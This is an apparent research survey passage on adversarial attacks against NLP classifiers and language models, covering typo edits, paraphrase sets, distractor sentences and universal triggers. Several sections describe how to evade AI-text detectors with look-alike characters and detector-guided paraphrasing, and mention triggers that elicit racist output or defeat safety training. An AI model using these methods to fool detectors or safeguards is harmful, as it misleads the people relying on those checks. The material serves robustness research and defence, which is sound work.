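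Pruthi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise misspelled words from their context. It receives each word's first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the input. When the network doesn't recognise a word, the system can leave the word unchanged, use a second network trained on more text, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

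The second network gave the fewest wrong words, but the neutral word gave the most robust classifier because it left the adversary fewer distinct outputs to choose from. With the neutral word, BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack rose from 45.8% to 75.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, clean accuracy fell further, from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the defence also replaced correctly spelled names.

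*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that share possible typos and replaces each word with its group's code before classification. "Aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt", so if these two words had separate codes, a typo could change one code into the other. As with merged synonyms, larger groups erase differences that the classifier needs, so the method balances the number of codes an adversary can reach against the loss of distinctions between frequent words.

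A sentence usually has few reachable codes, so Jones and colleagues can run the classifier on all of them and compute robust accuracy exactly, even when the adversary may make one edit in every word. Their robust accuracy averaged 71.3% over six language tasks. A spell checker like that of Pruthi and colleagues reached only 35.3% against a simple attack, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. But when Abad Rocamora and colleagues rebuilt both defences for film-review sentences, the encodings lowered clean accuracy more, from 92.4% to 83.9%, compared with 88.5% for the spell checker.

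They then tested how much each defence depends on the rules its designers had set for the attacker. There were five such rules, and they dropped one at a time while keeping the other four:

| Rule dropped | Charmer's success against the spell checker | Charmer's success against the encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Never change a word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
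| Leave the last character alone | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Leave the first character alone | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Change only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The encodings from Jones and colleagues protect as promised against edits in their set, but give almost no protection against edits outside it. Dropping the lower-case rule lets the attacker insert spaces, among other things, and a word split in two is probably hard for defences that work word by word. TextBugger (2019) already inserted spaces, so the rule excludes a known kind of attack.

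Character normalisation, which replaces unusual characters with standard ones before the tokenizer runs, works better against look-alike letters. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested it on a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, let 13% of the AI-written texts escape detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing more made no difference.

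NFKC normalisation, a standard Unicode procedure that merges variant forms of the same character, had no effect because it treats a Cyrillic "с" and a Latin "c" as different letters. A lookup table that maps common look-alikes to Latin letters cut evasion from 41% to 2%. Creanga and Dinu don't report how much the table harms performance on unattacked text. The harm is probably negligible in English, but the same table would corrupt genuine Russian. Their detector also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts as AI-written at its default threshold, so catching nearly all of the repaired texts is less impressive than it sounds.

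### Character edits and large language models

Typos can change a large language model's judgements, even though such models can often make sense of misspelled text. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked four models to score scientific papers on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. They then edited passages that the models had echoed in their reviews, looking for changes that raised the total score. An attack counted as successful if the total rose by at least one point. DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typos, succeeded on 87% of papers with GPT-4o-mini, 90% with GPT-4o, 81% with Llama-3.3-70B and 91% with Mistral-Small-3.1. The average rise was between 2.6 and 4.4 points. Inserting punctuation marks worked nearly as well.

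These figures probably overstate the effect of the typos. The attack queried the model about 50 times per paper and kept the highest score, so if a model's scores vary between runs, some of the rise would appear even without any edits. Attacks that replaced words or rewrote sentences in another style had similar success rates, which fits this explanation but would also be expected if the models are sensitive to any change. Scoring the unedited paper the same number of times and keeping the highest score would show how much of the rise comes from the edits. The four models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may react differently.

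## Building a set of paraphrases

No substitution list or edit limit describes free rewrites, so researchers define a paraphrase set by the programs that produce it. A generator $G$ proposes rewrites of a text $x$, a filter $F$ scores how well each one keeps the meaning, and the set contains the rewrites that score at least some threshold $\tau$:

$$B(x) = \{x\} \cup \{x' \in G(x) : F(x,x') \ge \tau\}$$

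A set of paraphrases depends on the generator, its settings and often on chance, as do the synonyms that an instructed language model returns. With ten rewrites per input, a tester can run the model being tested on all ten and learn exactly whether it withstands them, but will learn little about how it would handle an eleventh rewrite or the output of another generator.

### Translating into another language and back

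Back-translation turns an English sentence into, say, French and then turns the French back into English. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used French and Portuguese to find paraphrases that change a model's answer. Their translation systems give a probability $P(x'|x)$ of getting the sentence $x'$ back from $x$. These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided by the probability of getting the original back:

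$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

They accepted a paraphrase if $S$ was at least 0.0008, a threshold they fitted to crowdworkers' judgements. A paraphrase can therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass.

One target, a model that answers questions about images, correctly answered "Pink" to "What color is the tray?" but answered "Green" when "color" was spelled "colour." Back-translation did about as well as crowdworkers who had ten tries per sentence. It fooled the model while keeping the meaning in 36% of comparisons for image questions and 26% for film-review sentences, against 34% and 25% for the crowdworkers.

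People and back-translation often succeeded on different sentences, and people changed the wording more. For film reviews, people's rewrites had an average edit distance of 43.3 characters from the original, compared with 9.0 for back-translation. Only a person turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" Back-translation seems to mainly produce rewrites that stay close to the original wording.

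Researchers still use back-translation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests a direction in language models' internal activations that is meant to separate honesty from dishonesty. On the original questions, the direction separated the two almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On back-translated questions, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.58. Simple word swaps lowered it just as much.

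### Rewriting to a target sentence structure

Back-translation tends to keep the structure of a sentence. In 28.7% of the cases that Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, checked, the top levels of the grammatical structure didn't change at all. They built a generator that takes the desired structure as an input:

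1. They started from more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, in which the second sentence is a machine translation of the first one's Czech counterpart.
2. They ran a parser over both sentences to get their grammatical trees. The top two levels of a tree form a template. For "She drove home.", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
3. They trained a network to write the second sentence, given the first sentence and the second one's tree. For each new word, the network receives the previous word, a weighted summary of the original sentence and a weighted summary of the target tree.
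4. They trained another network to expand a template into a full tree, so that a user only has to choose a template.
5. To paraphrase a new sentence, they ran both networks with templates from the 20 most common ones. They then discarded outputs that shared too few word sequences with the original or whose sentence vectors were too far from it.

The filter let many bad outputs through. Crowdworkers rated 18.3% of a sample as not paraphrases and another 19.3% as ungrammatical, about the same rates as for back-translation. Some templates don't suit a given sentence. When the network had to turn "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question, it produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes ?"

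Iyyer and colleagues then attacked two classifiers, one that predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences and one that predicted whether one sentence follows from another. Each generator produced ten paraphrases per sentence. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier was right on the original and wrong on at least one paraphrase. Crowdworkers labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases from each generator, and a paraphrase counted as valid if their label matched the original's.

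| Task | Generator | Broken | Judged valid | Broken after training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Controlled | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Film reviews | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Sentence pairs | Controlled | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Sentence pairs | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate that valid controlled paraphrases break 32% of film reviews and valid back-translations break 14%. The controlled generator therefore still leads when invalid paraphrases are excluded. One successful paraphrase that looks invalid turned a review beginning "moody, heartbreaking" into a sentence without either word.

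Training on controlled paraphrases barely changed the film-review classifier's clean accuracy, from 83.1% to 83.0%. But Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates for the training and test paraphrases, and they warn that the improvement in robustness covers only those templates. Even with those templates, the generator's paraphrases still caused errors on almost a third of the sentences. The classifiers were also small recurrent networks from before BERT, so the percentages are of historical interest. The comparison between generators probably matters more, since it suggests that testing with back-translation alone misses many failures.

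### Mining rewrite rules

A generator's output is hard to inspect because each sentence has its own paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues turned their generated paraphrases into search-and-replace rules that apply to any matching sentence. When the model answered "What color is it?" and its paraphrase "Which color is it?" differently, they extracted the smallest change, "What" to "Which". They also proposed rules that include some context, such as "What color" to "Which color", and more general rules that use parts of speech, such as "What" plus any noun to "Which" plus that noun.

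They kept a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it produced were equivalent to the originals according to the score $S$. This removed "What" to "Which", which produces questions like "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules $r$ they looked for a set $R$ of at most $K$ that solves

$$\max_{|R| \le K} \; \sum_{x} \max_{r \in R}\; S(x, r(x)) \cdot A(x, r(x))$$

where $r(x)$ is the sentence after applying the rule, and $A$ is 1 if the rewrite counts as equivalent and changes the model's prediction, and 0 otherwise. The inner maximum credits each sentence only once, so a rule that breaks the same sentences as an earlier rule adds little. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but adding the most useful remaining rule at each step reaches at least 63% of the optimum.

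Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules for each task, and then to accept or reject 20 mined rules. The participants' own rules changed 3.0% of the correct predictions on image questions and 3.3% on film reviews. The mined rules they accepted changed 14.2% and 10.9%, and judging them took less time than writing rules. Replacing "movie" with "film" alone changed 2% of the film-review classifier's correct predictions.

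On average, participants accepted 17.3 of the 20 mined rules for film reviews, but only 8.7 of the 20 for image questions. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", turning "What is on?" into "What is in?" The automatic filter had passed all of these rules, so more than half of the image-question set would have been invalid without a human check.

The rules that participants approved formed a set small enough for a defender to read and test exhaustively. Ten rules applied one at a time give at most ten rewrites per sentence, and all their combinations in a fixed order give only 1,024. Adding rewritten sentences to the training data reduced errors on the rewritten test sentences from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews, with little change in clean accuracy. As in the experiment by Iyyer and colleagues, the test used the same rewrites as the training,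 so it did not measure errors on wordings outside the set, such as "What is the blue van's location?"

### Instructing a language model

An attacker can ask a language model to reword text, such as a harmful request or a student's essay, without training a paraphrase network. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan et al., 2025) uses this approach to evade detectors of AI-written text. These detectors are an unusual target because the correct label depends on who wrote the text. A language model's rewrite is still AI-written even if it garbles the meaning, so the attacker needs to preserve the meaning only to keep the text useful.

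Cheng and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B to rephrase a text in a different style without changing its meaning. A language model writes one token at a time, and ordinary paraphrasing picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. At each position, their attack instead takes up to 50 of the most probable tokens, appends each one to the text so far, and runs a detector on each result. It keeps the token that the detector scores as most human. A 100-token rewrite has up to $50^{100}$, or about $10^{170}$, possible versions, and the attack uses the detector's scores to choose one.

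They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts and measured how many AI-written texts it caught. The guided paraphrases below all used the same detector for guidance, a RoBERTa classifier from OpenAI that isn't in the table.

| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR, a classifier trained against paraphrasing | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
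| KGW, a watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram, a watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical test | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |

Guided paraphrasing reduced the detection rates of eight detectors by an average of 87.88% relative to their rates on unaltered text, compared with 30.27% for plain paraphrasing. Four of the eight caught fewer than 20% of unaltered texts, so a large relative drop for them is a small loss in practice. The results for MAGE and the watermarks are more worrying. Plain paraphrasing caused most of the drop for the KGW watermark, which is a statistical pattern in word choice, while the guidance caused most of the drop for MAGE.

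Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because good detectors all learn roughly the same features of human writing. If so, robustness to plain paraphrases is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can test paraphrases against any decent detector.

The evidence that the rewrites keep the meaning is weaker. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate them from 1 to 5, and 87% of the guided paraphrases scored 4 or 5. In one paraphrase rated 5, an internet upgrade "only available for initial support" became "only accessible through limited channels", which doesn't clearly mean the same thing.

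A set made by a language model also reflects the model's tendencies. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories to reverse the verdict of a classifier that labels them as true or invented. Each had up to ten attempts per story, with the classifier's confidence as feedback. Llama 3.3 made invented stories pass as true in 90.6% of cases, but made true stories pass as invented in only 4.2%. People succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions.

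Llama 3.3's rewrites looked more truthful to the classifier whether the model was asked to make stories look true or invented. When Pfründer and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase, without mentioning deception, the classifier still labeled 35.4% of invented stories as true after one attempt, compared with 53.8% under the full instructions. A defender who used only this generator would conclude that the classifier almost never mistakes a rewritten true story for an invented one, although rewrites by people caused that mistake about half the time. The study tested one classifier and used prompts without examples, so a better prompt might produce rewrites that make true stories look invented.

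Llama's rewrites kept the meaning better than people's, however. When 349 other participants judged whether each rewrite fitted a three-sentence summary of the original story, they rated Llama's rewrites as highly as the originals and people's rewrites lower. Pfründer and colleagues had to discard the 70 lowest-rated human attacks before the comparison.

Using surface features to filter out harmful paraphrases looks unpromising. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) presents a paraphrase generator aimed at question-answering models. Its paraphrases that lead to wrong answers are slightly longer and somewhat more complex than its harmless ones, but length alone doesn't separate the two groups.

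### Drawing a region around a sentence's vector

Testing a sample of paraphrases proves nothing about the rest, so some researchers try to prove that a model gives the same answer for all of them. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier labels the vector. If the vectors of all of a sentence's paraphrases lie within some region, and the classifier provably gives the same answer everywhere in that region, then it gives the same answer for every paraphrase, including those nobody has written.

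Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tried this on two tasks where a missed paraphrase matters. A chatbot may have to recognise every way of asking whether it is a robot, and may have to recognise medical questions so that it doesn't give medical advice. Their classifier takes each sentence as a vector of 30 numbers. The simplest region is a cube that extends $\epsilon$ from that vector in each dimension.

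Their alternative, the semantic box, uses altered versions of the sentence. They generate several versions with typos, word changes or a paraphrase generator, encode them all, and take the smallest and largest value in each dimension:

$$H = \{v : \min_i E(s_i)_j \le v_j \le \max_i E(s_i)_j \text{ for every dimension } j\}$$

Here $E(s_i)$ is the vector of the $i$-th version of the sentence, and the original counts as one of the versions. Before drawing boxes, the method rotates the vectors so that the directions in which the sentences differ most line up with the axes, which makes the boxes tighter.

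They measured the share of regions with a proof and the share of a large collection of altered sentences whose vectors fell inside some region:

| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: contained | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
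| Semantic box | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes have by far the most proofs, even though Casadio and colleagues checked them with a weaker proof program than they used for the other two rows. But for medical questions these cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences, so the proofs cover almost nothing a user might type. Boxes are better than cubes of similar volume, and training the classifier on the worst points in the boxes raised the proved share to 45.1% for robot questions and 82.2% for medical ones.

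Even the boxes' coverage figures overstate how well the boxes cover paraphrases. The altered robot questions contained only typos and word-level edits, such as repeated words or a changed tense, and no reworded questions like "Am I speaking with a person?" The medical collection did include the output of a paraphrase generator, as one of twelve kinds of change. A true paraphrase can have a vector well outside the box, and neither figure measures how often this happens.

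Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. Most points in a region are not the vector of any sentence, and some sentences in it may differ in meaning from the original. The researchers asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. A successful proof for a box drawn around both sentences guarantees that the classifier gives the wrong answer to the second.

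The harm from including an unrelated sentence in the region depends on the class. If the classifier filters for questions that need a special answer, the unrelated sentence only triggers an unnecessary disclaimer. But if the region is supposed to contain only safe requests, a dangerous request inside it gets certified as safe.

In a later experiment with Vicuna's rewrites among the altered sentences, training on boxes raised the share of robot questions that the classifier caught from 91.3% to 98.6%, but the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With the largest of the three sentence encoders, whose boxes were vastly bigger, that share fell from 96.7% to 60.2%. Both drops are what one would expect if the boxes contain unrelated sentences, although they don't show how many.

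*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a check on the encoder that uses two finite lists for each text $x$. $G_{\text{inv}}$ contains edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms or a switch from active to passive, and $G_{\text{sig}}$ contains edits that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. The check compares how far the edits move the vector:

$$\Delta^2(x) = \min_{x' \in G_{\text{sig}}(x)} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2 \;-\; \max_{x' \in G_{\text{inv}}(x)} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2$$

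If $\Delta^2$ is positive, every listed change of meaning moves the vector further than every listed paraphrase, so a distance cut-off separates the two lists. If it is zero or negative, any ball around $x$ that contains all the listed paraphrases also contains a sentence with a different meaning. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only the edits on the two lists, and someone has to write those lists for every text.

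## Building a set of inserted and appended text

An attacker can also leave the original text whole and add something to it, for example by editing a web page to mislead a system that answers questions from it. Let $x+s$ be the text $x$ with an addition $s$, $q$ the question the model has to answer, and $T$ the additions the attacker may use. The perturbation set is then

$$B(x) = \{x\} \cup \{x+s : s \in T \text{ and } s \text{ leaves the correct answer to } q \text{ unchanged}\}$$

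A text in this set does not have to be similar to the original. The correct answer stays the same because the added text is irrelevant to the question.

### Irrelevance in place of similarity

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) chose this kind of set because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which makes reliable paraphrases hard to generate. They call an added sentence compatible if it doesn't contradict the correct answer. Edit distance is as poor a limit for added text as it is for invisible characters.

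Distractors also expose models that miss a difference in meaning, whereas synonym swaps expose models that treat a change in wording as a change in meaning. Suppose the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880. "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" doesn't answer it, but a model that mostly matches words may confuse that sentence with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880", which would.

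Robustness to small changes doesn't necessarily protect a model against distractors. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained a BERT model against gradient-based perturbations. The model scored best on Jia and Liang's distractor tests, but mostly because it answered ordinary questions better.

The same added text can be irrelevant to one question and change the answer to another. In a problem from *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a benchmark of maths problems in Bangla, a shirt needs 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white. The added text gives the price of a bolt and a discount, which are irrelevant to how many bolts the shirt needs but would matter if the question were what they cost. For a film review, the question is what the reviewer thinks overall, so almost any added opinion is relevant. Sets of additions therefore suit narrow questions better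 than judgements about a whole text.

### Distractor sentences for reading comprehension

Jia and Liang worked with SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their main attack, AddSent, builds a sentence that looks like an answer:

1. It changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with near neighbours in GloVe. "Tesla" and "1880" become "Tadakatsu" and "1881".
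2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, such as "Chicago" for "Prague".
3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules.
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others reject versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

GloVe often places words with different meanings close together. This is a problem when building synonym lists, but it helps in step 1, where the new sentence must differ in meaning from the original.

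AddSent tries each approved sentence at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. Each question has at most five approved sentences, so the attack checks them all and finds the exact worst case within that set. AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random. AddAny ignores grammar and searches the question's words and a list of 1,000 common words for the ten-word sequence that misleads the model most. AddCommon does the same without the question's words, which still leaves $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ possible sequences.

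Jia and Liang measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. These are averages over their four main models:

| Addition | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 |
| AddSent | 31.3 |
| AddAny | 6.7 |

AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. When AddSent made one of the four main models fail, the model's answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

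To check that the sentences didn't mislead people, Jia and Liang gave the same questions to crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. The AddSent figure understates human performance because the attack keeps the worst of up to five results. People sometimes make mistakes even on unaltered paragraphs, so more attempts make at least one wrong answer more likely. When people failed only on the altered version, they took their answer from the added sentence just 27.3% of the time. Jia and Liang also read 100 sentences that had fooled a model and found only one that could count as answering the question, because it had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

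Training on distractors raised one model's F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varies both the distractor's position and the fake answers during training.

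### One string for many inputs

AddSent writes a new sentence for every question. A universal trigger is one fixed piece of text that causes errors when added to many different inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, find one by solving

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(\theta, s+x, \tilde{y})\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants and the average runs over many inputs $x$. The search starts from a meaningless string such as "the the the". It uses HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over a batch of inputs, to find replacement words that make the wrong answer more likely, and repeats this over many batches.

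An attacker who must use one string for everything can't do better than one who chooses a string for each input:

$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(\theta, s+x, y)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{s} L(\theta, s+x, y)\right]$$

A model can therefore withstand every universal trigger and still fail against tailored additions. But anyone can copy a trigger and use it without access to the model. Wallace and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of them. They excluded sentiment words from the search for triggers, since adding "amazing" to a negative review might change its correct label.

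Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence followed from the first, adding the word "nobody" to the front of it lowered the accuracy of three models from about 90% to at most 0.5%. The search for this word had used only two of the models. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so the trigger exploited a bias that the models shared.

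It is doubtful that "nobody" leaves the correct answer unchanged, because a reader trying to make sense of the edited text may take it as a negation. But "championship" is not a negation, and it also reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three models, so changed labels can't explain most of the effect.

Triggers transferred less reliably in reading comprehension. One built around "new york" made the model it was tuned on give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, but it succeeded on 5.9% to 9.4% with three other models. A second "new york" trigger, tuned on two separately trained copies of the original model, succeeded on 30.7% with one of those three models, and removing some of its words raised that to 51.3%. A trigger for the language model GPT-2 produced explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples from that model and 58% of samples from a larger version. Tuned suffixes that defeat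 safety training later built on the same idea.

### Position, length and fluency

Designers of these sets have made different choices:

| Set | Position | Length | Fluent | Same text for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | End | One sentence | Yes | No |
| AddAny | End | Ten words | No | No |
| Wallace and colleagues, film reviews | Start | One to ten words | No | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues, reading comprehension | Start | About ten words | No | Yes, for each question type |

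Jia and Liang chose the end of the paragraph because readers expect the first sentence to state the topic, and because a sentence inserted in the middle can break pronoun references such as "he". A designer who fixes the position for these reasons should still test others, given what happened to Jia and Liang's retrained model. An attack may also work better in a position other than the one it was tuned for. Wallace and colleagues tuned their trigger for "why" questions at the start of paragraphs, but its success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4% when they moved it to the end.

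Longer additions reduce accuracy more. On positive film reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger, 29% with three words and 13% with ten. A proof of robustness to insertions has to assume a limit on their length, and that limit has to be realistic, because an attacker who can edit a web page can add far more than ten words.

Inserted nonsense is unlikely to change the correct answer. Jia and Liang did not try to stop AddAny's word sequences from contradicting the correct answer, and found no contradictions in 100 cases. But simple checks can detect nonsense, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out, and a defender could remove it before the model reads the text. That paper and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) therefore look for triggers that read naturally. Natural sentences are harder to filter out, but they can also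 convey information that changes the correct answer, so a set of fluent additions needs more careful label checks.

### When an addition changes the answer

The answer to the shirt problem is 3 bolts. If the attacker adds that the collar needs one more bolt, of green fibre, the correct answer becomes 4. A model that still answers 3 has made a mistake, but a test that assumes all additions are irrelevant would count it as robust. Length and fluency can't distinguish the collar sentence from the one about prices.

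Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built a more careful set for school maths problems. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distracting clauses per problem template, and a person chose one that was plausible but didn't change the answer. They checked a sample of the finished problems by hand. They also wrote a neutral filler clause for each distractor, with the same numbers but no suggestion of a calculation, so that a difference in accuracy between problems with the distractor and problems with the filler can't come from the added length or the extra numbers.

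Asking a language model to keep a text's meaning doesn't ensure that it will. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, instructed GPT-4o to add text to maths problems while leaving the original question intact, and retried up to 20 times until DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, also appeared to get 114 of the altered problems wrong. When people checked those 114, only 60% still had the original meaning. R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of that 60%, or roughly 55 problems, which is about half of the apparent successes.

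Some additions don't change the correct answer but are still relevant to the problem. One example is the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" R1 gave 61 as the length of a triangle's side before this question was added. Afterward, it ran into a contradiction and chose 175, citing the suggestion in the problem.

Adding related text can also help a model. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top guesses included "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the model's top guesses shifted to words like "Spanish". A test that includes helpful additions will make a model look more robust than it is.

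### Irrelevant text and reasoning models

Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), found that adding irrelevant sentences to school maths problems sharply reduced accuracy, and that telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped. Qu and Gomes cite a later benchmark with reported drops of up to 65% from a single irrelevant clause.

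Reasoning models handle some kinds of irrelevant text much better. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. With 20 rules, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 98.1% to 96.4% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 fell from 68.1% to 54.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.9% to 76.6%, so the problem remains. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open-weight models tested remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and some made no errors even with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 dropped to 65% accuracy with 64 rules.

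The best-known result on fixed distractors is weaker than it sounds. Rajeev and colleagues took three additions that didn't depend on the problem and tested them on 225 new problems. One was a remark about saving 20% of one's earnings, another was the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third was the question about 175. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting an error on any of the three versions. But even three runs without any additions would contain at least one error

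$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the time if errors were independent. They probably aren't, since models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the true chance figure is lower. A fair baseline would still give the unaltered problem three tries.

The results for single additions are more informative. The savings remark multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 multiplied it by 2.0. The cat fact left it unchanged, although the paper's abstract says that sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only three or four errors, so doubling it adds only three or four more. With the additions, R1 used more than twice as many tokens as on the original problem in 16.2% of cases, and OpenAI's o1 did so in 9.9%, though some of these increases would have happened anyway because response length varies between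 runs.

Distractors that resemble the task lower scores more than unrelated text does. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added text to eleven benchmarks covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 without added text, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with a distractor that a language model had written for the question. These averages are harmonic means, so one very low score pulls them down. With the written distractors, the score on competition maths fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, while the score on questions that need several documents fell from 84.0 to 33.0.

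Some of that larger drop may come from changed labels. Lee and colleagues describe removing distractors that help with the task, but an invented document that supports a different answer could presumably pass this filter. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers rejected such sentences.

Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer when distractors were present, whereas reasoning protected GPT-5.4 in *QMFOL*. This may be because a model can work out that a logical rule is irrelevant, but thinking for longer may not reveal that a plausible document is misleading. In *DAGGER* (2026), which adds distractors to Bangla maths problems, the accuracy of reasoning models still fell by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points, although they used about 5.2 times as many tokens as standard models. Quantities belonging to related people or objects were the most disruptive distractors.

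Qu and Gomes looked for the cause inside Llama-3.3-70B. They took problems that the model solved with the filler clause but not with the distractor, and replaced the model's internal representation of the distractor version with that of the filler version, one layer at a time. Replacing it at layers up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 the replacement restored only a tenth. Their other experiments suggest that, between those layers, the model selects which operations to perform. The distractor therefore seems to make it select the wrong operations, rather than misread a number or make an arithmetic error.

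Training on distractors can reduce the damage if the distractors are strong enough. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on strong distractors also helped on problems unlike those in training. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained one model both to write misleading hints for maths problems and to solve the problems despite them. The hints are usually half-true steps towards a solution, and those from a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the accuracy of GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. Training with hints that changed as the solver improved produced larger gains on ordinary maths problems than training with a fixed set, even one written by the stronger Gemini 3 Flash.

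## Checking that the changes keep the meaning and the label

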